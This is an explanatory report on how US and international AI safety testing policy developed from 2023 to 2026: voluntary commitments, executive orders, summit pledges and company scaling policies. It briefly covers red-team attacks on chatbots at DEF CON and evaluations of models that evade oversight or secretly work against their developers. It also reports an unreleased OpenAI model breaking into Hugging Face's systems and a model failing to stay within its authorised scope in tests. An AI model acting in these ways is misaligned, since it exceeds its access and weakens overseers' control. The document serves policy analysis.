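Two presidents acted on AI without waiting for Congress between 2023 and 2026. The Biden administration persuaded leading companies to promise to test their models, then ordered the Commerce Department to collect test results under a Cold War law. President Trump ended that reporting requirement on the day he returned to office. Twenty months later, he signed new promises with six companies.

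### The eight promises of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments, which appear in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

1. carry out internal and external red teaming;
2. work towards sharing information about dangers with one another and with governments;
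3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal employees;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example through watermarks;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

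The first promise comes closest to a testing rule. It covers "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" for dangers such as misuse, harm to society and threats to national security. The companies would develop a testing regime "for all major public releases of new models within scope" and draw on independent experts, with particular attention to weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-copying and discrimination. At the Senate hearing in May, Altman had suggested tests for two of these dangers, self-copying and biological weapons.

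The White House wrote in its introduction that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them to the public. But none of the eight promises set a pass mark for safety tests or required a company to withhold a model that did badly. The companies agreed to publish their safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities where these could be published responsibly. That exception was sensible, but it let each company decide what to leave out.

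The promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as a model better than GPT-4 or Claude 2. The companies therefore had not promised to red-team the models they were already selling, and a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader might never have had to test one. Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House changed the scope at that point to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024.

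If the developer of the invented model finishes it a week after a rival releases something better, the model is behind the frontier and the July promise to red-team does not cover it. The September wording does, as long as the model is more powerful than the developer's previous one. Neither version defines "overall more powerful", so a developer could argue either way about a model that is better than its predecessor at writing code but worse at chemistry.

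The White House called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

### The red-teaming contest at DEF CON

In August 2023 the White House backed a public test of chatbots at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. According to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part. They tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI on a platform built by Scale AI. SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran the event with the AI Village, which hosted it at the convention.

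Each contestant had 50 minutes and a list of 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) calls the format "jeopardy-style", which in hacking contests means players pick challenges from a board and score points for those they complete. The tasks included getting a chatbot to produce political misinformation, show bias against a group of people, help breach computer security or claim to be sentient.

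The organisers published their findings the following year. According to ITPro Today, contestants found it rather hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but very easy to make them state falsehoods. CyberScoop's account was gloomier, saying that the event exposed wide gaps in the safety systems of models already on the market. The two accounts are compatible. Companies train chatbots to refuse certain requests, but a chatbot has no reason to refuse an innocent question about history and may still invent the answer.

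The contestants sent an average of about 74 messages each and made 2,702 submissions in total, or 1.2 per person. These figures do not give a failure rate, because some contestants were professional hackers and others were members of the public, and one person might send dozens of messages trying to get a single bad answer.

The main strength of the DEF CON contest was that outsiders did the testing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a critical review from 2024, examined the contest and five other exercises, and in those five a company had tested its own model. The review notes that industry teams do not disclose all their methods. At DEF CON, a large and varied group tested the products of several companies, and the organisers published the results.

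The contest could show very little about the dangers that most worried Amodei and other witnesses in Congress. Fifty minutes is too short to test whether a model would help a novice through months of laboratory work, and a convention hall full of volunteers is unsuitable for such a test. The contest was also not pre-deployment testing, because the models were already on the market.

It also rewarded single successes. According to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, participants in the 2023 event looked for one-off prompts that worked on several models, while the following year's event concentrated on reporting flaws in one model. A single prompt proves that a failure is possible, but to fix the failure, a developer also needs to know how often it happens and under what conditions.

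### Whether the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check whether the companies kept their promises. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had carried out external red teaming, and scored all 16 signers on information the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

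The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that build the most advanced models, took the top six places.

Companies did worse on testing than the average suggests. Wang and colleagues published every individual score, so readers can count how many companies met the indicators closest to the four questions.

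| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Internal red teaming | 7 |
| External red teaming | 8 |
| Red teaming that covered all the listed risks | 2 |
| Published safety evaluations | 5 |
| Shared non-public information with the government | 2 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to meet the third and fifth indicators. They earned the point for sharing information by agreeing to give the US AI Safety Institute, a new federal body, access to their models.

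A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, but a company may have tested its models without publishing anything. Apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence of what they had done. Some signers may also have had no model that the promises covered. Wang and colleagues scored each company's best-known model, but under the September wording, a company that had not built a better model since signing did not have to do any red teaming.

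Other features of the scoring raised the average. Fourteen companies received full marks for watermarking, many because they make no models that produce sound or images. Without the watermarking commitment, the average falls from 53 to 47 per cent. Every indicator also counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for describing what its model can do, as it would in ordinary advertising, as it gets for letting outsiders attack the model.

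The paper also gives two different average scores for protecting model weights, 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero on this promise in the text and full marks in the table. The error hardly affects the overall results, because the headline average rounds to 53 per cent either way.

The two researchers at first agreed on 75.6 per cent of the scores. About half of the answers were yes, so two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore roughly midway between chance and complete agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises. For instance, they found it hard to decide what a company must do to "protect children".

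Even perfect scoring could not show whether the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before it promised to red-team its later models, and it might have tested those anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they have done differently because of it.

### What section 4.2 of the executive order required

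President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 applied to private companies (Federal Register, 2023). A president can bind companies only through powers he already has, so the section relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives him authority over industry for national defence. The section's stated purpose was to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

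The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to do so. The order defined this as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because users often find ways around them.

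A developer cannot apply this definition to a model that it has not yet trained. The order therefore set compute thresholds that would apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, so a university laboratory could have crossed that line. Presumably the order set the lower threshold because a specialised model could become dangerous in biology with far less computation than a general one.

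A covered company had to tell the federal government about three things:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were protected;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The section did not provide for publishing any of this information.

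The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidance on red teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-copying. After that, they would report how their models performed in tests based on the guidance. A lawyer could read this as assuming that every company would run those tests, but the section never required them to. The ambiguity may explain why Heim and Koessler described the duty in two different ways. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, likewise wrote of "AI model testing and reporting requirements".

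The order's reporting provisions did not make a model's release depend on a test result or let an official delay it.

### The order applied to the invented model

The invented model takes about 2 × 10^26 operations to train, twice the general threshold. Because the order covered planned work, its developer would have had to report before training began and keep the government informed afterwards.

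If the developer's own testers had then found that the model reliably helped novices with three of the difficult steps in making a pathogen, the developer would have had to report this and describe any safeguards it had added. It could still have released the model the next day, with or without the safeguards. But officials would have known about the danger, and could have warned other agencies or urged the developer to wait.

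Before the guidance appeared, if the developer had skipped the biological tests to save six weeks, it could have truthfully reported that it had no results on biological weapons. This kind of reporting duty puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because only companies that test for dangers can have bad results to report. The disadvantage would have been small, since a bad report had no automatic consequences, but cautious lawyers might still have advised against testing.

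The developer would probably not have had to report its computers. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. The 50,000 chips in the earlier example have a combined peak of

50,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 4.9 × 10^19,

or about half of that. The order did not specify the numerical precision of the operations, however, and chips can do more of them each second with less precise numbers.

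### Objections to the Defense Production Act, and the proposed rule

Critics doubted that the Defense Production Act could support such a duty. The Mercatus Center objected that an order driven by concern about broader harms to society, such as discrimination and job losses, was based on a Cold War law for national defence. The Act was also a strange choice because presidents normally use it to make sure the country has enough of something it needs, and a shortage of AI models was not a concern.

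The objection is stronger against the order as a whole than against section 4.2. That section required reports on biological weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, all of which plainly concern national security. A demand for information is also a modest use of government power. Requiring companies to get approval before release would have been much harder to defend under the same law, which is probably one reason the order required reports rather than approval. For the same reason, a president who wanted a real licensing system would have needed Congress.

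In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring developers above the compute threshold and owners of large clusters to file the reports regularly. The regulation would not be binding until the department had invited comments and issued a final version, and it had not issued one when the administration changed. Repealing a final rule would have required the next administration to follow a formal procedure, which takes longer than revoking an order.

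### Revocation and a partial reversal

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department had until 28 January 2024 to require reports, so the duty to report may have been in force for less than a year. Three days after the revocation, he signed another order directing agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Wang and colleagues point out that the revocation did not undo the commitments of 2023.

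CIO Dive reports that he considered the duty to submit safety tests too burdensome and hostile to innovation. That burden is easy to exaggerate. Five employees paid $300,000 a year to work full-time on reports about the hypothetical model would have cost $1.5 million, or 1 per cent of the cost of training. Companies had better reasons to worry about confidentiality, because foreign spies would want a government file describing how each laboratory protects its weights.

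In June 2026 the administration partly reversed itself. After Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about hacking, President Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit frontier models for voluntary government review before release. The order did not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the fact sheet for the order, still called the Biden policies "overreaching and harmful". Democrats replied that Trump had earlier rejected some of the measures he was now adopting.

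### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The first four were among the first seven companies to sign the 2023 commitments. The other three, Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, did not sign the accord.

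The companies agreed to four layers of checks. They would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend, during training and deployment. An internal team would make sure that the monitoring worked, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would also assess whether it did. An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and see that the company fixed any problems.

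| Instrument | Must the developer test? | Who does the testing? | Who sees the results? | What follows from a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments of 2023 | No law obliges it to, but it promised red teaming of covered models | The developer and independent experts | The public, except for details the developer withholds as unsafe | Whatever the developer decides |
| Order 14110, section 4.2 | No, but it had to report the tests it ran | Usually the developer | The federal government | Nothing automatic |
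| Accord of 2026 | No law obliges it to, but it promised to monitor its models | The developer, while an outsider assesses its controls | The board committee | The company promises to fix the problem |

The promise to fix problems goes further than the 2023 commitments, in which the companies agreed only to look for problems and report them. But the signers did not agree to fix problems before release, and in other ways they promised less than the companies did in 2023. The passages of the accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) include no commitment to publish test results or share them with the government. The outside auditor would assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which is a different task from testing the model. An auditor could truthfully report that the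 invented model's developer had excellent monitoring without testing the model's knowledge of pathogens.

Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge and leaves open who the auditors will be. President Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq still sees value in the outside audits, because companies in finance and health care already rely on them and detailed technical rules could soon be out of date. The comparison with finance is limited, because the law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, and an auditor who approves false accounts can be sued or lose the right to practise. The accord itself would impose no penalty on an AI auditor.

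Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signers did not settle on a single method of testing, but agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from strict rules about who may do this work, but the question is fair. Under the accord, a company could hire a biosecurity laboratory or a small consultancy with no experience of frontier models, and either would count as an independent evaluator.

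Some of the promised work has begun. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators and linked them to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models, including some unreleased OpenAI models, could secretly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR, the successor to the ARC Evals team that tested GPT-4, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training.

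These agreements go further than the accord requires. OpenAI says it will give the evaluators access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of its models as each assessment needs, and it expects public reports to follow. Brundage and colleagues recommended this kind of deep access for auditors. The work focuses on whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they did not, so it would not necessarily show whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI also chose the evaluators itself, in the same week that California sued it over safety failures.

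The government has mostly acted as an organiser. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have its board committee meet by the same day. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for setting the standards they are supposed to check.

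## The Bletchley and Seoul summits and the companies' own testing policies

The first international summit on AI safety opened at Bletchley Park in Britain on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed his executive order. Six months later, at a second summit in Seoul, companies agreed to hold back a model if they could not make its risks acceptable, a promise that the White House commitments had not included. Each company would decide for itself which risks were acceptable.

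### Two texts from Bletchley Park

The Bletchley summit produced two texts on frontier AI, and China joined only the weaker one, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration, which was not binding on developers, lists 28 countries and the European Union. They affirmed that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The governments also promised to work on evaluation methods, but accepted that national approaches might differ.

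The second text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is the British chair's summary of a smaller meeting on 2 November between company leaders, ten countries and the European Union. It records that the participants agreed on the need to assess new models rigorously before and after deployment. Developers would devise and run tests. Governments recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" and planned to share the results, where they safely could, with other countries where the model would be used. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute at the summit to do some of this work.

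The UK government called this a move away from companies alone deciding whether their models were safe. It gave outsiders a larger role in testing, but no government gained the power to stop a release, and the chair's summary contains nothing about what should happen after a bad result.

### The promise made at Seoul

Britain and South Korea held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

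The full text of the commitments is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless it adequately reduced them. It would explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples. It would also describe its safeguards and what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If no safeguards could keep the risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Each company would publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, in France.

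The companies would seek advice on the thresholds from governments "as appropriate", but no government had to approve the thresholds. Two companies could therefore treat the same model differently and both keep the commitments. If the developer of the invented model had signed them, it might have defined intolerable risk as a model that takes a novice through every step of making a known pathogen. It could then release its model, which reliably helps with three difficult steps but fails on two. A stricter company that set its threshold at help with most of the steps would have to add safeguards to the model or withhold it.

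The signers also wrote that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", might evolve, as long as they gave their reasons publicly. The promise not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV, so on a literal reading a company could weaken even that promise by publishing an explanation. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

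### The change of emphasis at Paris and New Delhi

Later summits paid less attention to dangerous models. The change began at Seoul, where the leaders' session covered innovation and inclusivity as well as the Bletchley commitments. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Government, the ten countries and the European Union that had joined the testing meeting at Bletchley placed safety alongside innovation and inclusivity.

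France's AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, focused mostly on investment, jobs, energy use and AI for the public good. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, emphasised economic development and wider access to the technology. Neither summit made testing compulsory, but the Paris summit was the deadline for the frameworks promised at Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined the commitments by 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit opened.

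### How a frontier safety policy works

A frontier safety policy sets out which test results would oblige a company to add safeguards or hold back a model. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), these policies typically provide for evaluations during training, before deployment and afterward, and for halting development or deployment if the safeguards are insufficient.

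Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, for example, covers models that could give significant help with chemical and biological weapons to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The company tests its models for signs of this capability and, if a model might have it, applies a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material, and measures to prevent theft of the model's weights. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

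The testing has proved harder than Anthropic expected. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a post explaining version 3.0 that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though passing did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models usually appear before such a study ends. It therefore applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. A developer that followed the same approach with the invented model would probably add classifiers and release it without finding out whether a novice could use it to make a pathogen.

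Anthropic has also changed how it recognises a dangerous result. It specified its evaluations in advance in the first version of the policy, from September 2023. In October 2024 it began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. This is a reasonable response to a fast-changing technology, but it makes the policy harder for outsiders to check, because judging such an argument takes expertise and access to the evidence, while anyone can compare a score with a published limit.

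OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It originally graded its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. A revision in April 2025 removed persuasion from the main list and kept only the high and critical levels. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and critical models also need them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but OpenAI's leadership makes the decision. The revision also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

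### Whether public and political pressure produced the policies

Anthropic published its first policy on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Bletchley and eight months before Seoul, so neither summit's agreement can have caused it. The preparations for Bletchley might have affected the timing. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the UK government said it had encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, and a minister repeated this in a statement to Parliament on 9 November. The White House promises of July may also have influenced Anthropic, but its policy went further by setting capability thresholds and committing the company to pause.

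The company gives other reasons. It wanted to force itself to make safeguards a condition of launching a model, and it hoped competitors would copy the policy and governments would later base laws on it. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Competition for staff may have helped the policy spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but it is a plausible way for policies to spread without pressure from voters or governments.

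Political pressure explains the later policies better than the first ones, which a few companies created for their own reasons before governments persuaded others to follow. At Seoul, companies without a framework promised to publish one by a fixed date, and several that had shown little sign of writing one did so. Anna Makanju of OpenAI said there that the commitments would promote wider use of practices like the framework OpenAI had adopted the year before.

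Weaker political pressure may also have made the promises easier to abandon. In 2026, when Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, it named "an anti-regulatory political climate" as one of the reasons. Competition had intensified over the same period, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of politics.

### How independent reviewers grade the policies

At least 12 developers had published policies by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all 12 on how well they would identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score 54 per cent.

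Most companies could triple their scores by copying rules that a competitor already follows, so unsolved scientific problems do not fully explain the low grades. Even the best combination of existing practices would miss almost half of what the reviewers wanted. They complained that vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

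These grades measure the written policies against the reviewers' own idea of a good one. They do not measure whether a company follows its policy or how carefully it tests, so they are not comparable with the scores of Wang and colleagues, who looked for evidence of what companies had done.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

In August 2026, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company also stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

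On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

OpenAI nevertheless began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, first to selected customers, according to AFP. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full cyber capabilities. The version for the general public refuses advanced hacking requests. The release is consistent with the framework, because "Critical" describes what a model can do and obliges OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, but does not forbid release. The public's protection therefore depends on whether the refusals work, which is a separate question from whether OpenAI graded the model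 correctly.

The classification delayed training and limited access to a valuable product. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring also adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. A company that regarded its policy only as publicity would have had little reason to accept these burdens, although the Hugging Face breach had also made inaction embarrassing.

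The framework's weakness was that OpenAI could change the rules just as they were about to be tested. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. It had similarly settled its standards for GPT-4 only after training the model. OpenAI said that the changes made its safeguards tougher, but it could also loosen them at such a moment.

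Later in September OpenAI went further and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best example so far of a company withholding a finished frontier model because of a test result. No law required OpenAI to do this, and no outsider could have forced it to.

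### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

According to wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic's original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improve faster than its safety measures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, likewise describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next level.

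Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations.

In the first situation, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, has contained the risk. It would then delay until its own protections were at least as good.

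Anthropic has not promised to wait in the most worrying case, when two companies are level and one of them has weak safeguards. Commercial pressure to release would also be strongest then. In version 3.1 the company added that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it had always been free to do so.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It also says some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, the think tank RAND has concluded that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

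The argument is sound if pausing would increase the danger from other companies by more than it reduced the danger from Anthropic, but Anthropic has not shown this. Its customers might move to a less careful competitor, but a public pause by a leading developer might also lead governments to act or other companies to slow down. OpenAI halted some training for two weeks in August 2026, during a fiercely competitive year, so a company can stop briefly by itself. That is little evidence about whether a company could wait six months.

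Critics also felt misled. One contributor to the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had invited him to hold it to that. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and asks why other companies should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had acted because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

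The change has affected present models less than the criticism might suggest, because Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. The loss is greater for future models. Nobody yet knows how to safeguard them adequately, so a promise to wait would have mattered most for them.

Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. In version 3.0, a model crossed the higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert support. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, requires that the model be able to replace scarce world-leading specialists, which makes the threshold harder to cross. But the revision also counts weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, while the earlier version required far more damage.

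The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to an AI-written summary in the Swedish news article *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026). Anthropic was then preparing to go public.

The four questions give these answers for the summit texts and the two company policies.

| Instrument | Must the developer test? | Who does the testing? | Who sees the results? | What follows from a bad result? |
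|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing statement | No law obliges it to | The developer, with external evaluations that governments encourage | Governments, which may share them | Not specified |
| Seoul commitments | No law obliges it to, but it promised to assess risks before deployment | The developer, taking account of outside tests as appropriate | The public, except for sensitive details that governments may see | More safeguards, or no development or release in the extreme |
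| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | No law obliges it to, but it promised regular risk reports | Anthropic, with outside tests as appropriate | Staff and the board in full; the public with redactions | The chief executive and one other officer usually decide; delay is promised only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI's framework since April 2025 | No law obliges it to, but it promised to test for listed dangers | OpenAI, sometimes with outside testers | OpenAI's leadership; the public sees a summary | More safeguards before release, or during development at the Critical level |

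### Whether companies grade themselves

Under both policies, the company designs the tests, runs them, judges the results and decides how to respond. It can also change the standard for passing. In May 2025, the month in which Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, it amended the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders in general. The earlier wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. Anthropic (2026) called this a minor revision. It may have been, since few companies can stop a skilled and determined employee, but that is harder to argue when the change came in the same month the safeguards were first applied.

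Anthropic also judged its own lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Outsiders learned of these problems only because the company chose to publish them. The delay was trivial, but without those techniques the evaluations could have missed some of the models' abilities, as had happened with GPT-3. Anthropic concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

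The safety goals Anthropic introduced in 2026 work in much the same way. One was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company compared the two and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal, built the system and graded the result itself, though the comparison may well be sound.

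Version 3.0 requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted the public version too heavily for readers to judge it properly. In February 2026 the company said that none of its models yet required such a review, though it was running trials. A later revision allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, to request a review and approve the reviewer. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods in an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

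The companies reply that their policies have changed their behavior. Anthropic says it developed its classifiers to comply with its own ASL-3 standard. After the campaigner Nathan Calvin listed the abandoned pledge among his criticisms, Amodei replied by pointing to the company's aggressive filtering of biological material and its delay of the Mythos model. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic, accepts that such decisions came at substantial cost. Companies also know their models best, and a regulator with fewer experts might run worse tests. These are good reasons for companies to do much of the testing, but weaker reasons to let them alone decide whether a model has passed.

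Anthropic largely agrees. In the same policy that removed the pledge to pause, it wrote that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. On 12 September 2026 Amodei took a step in this direction by committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

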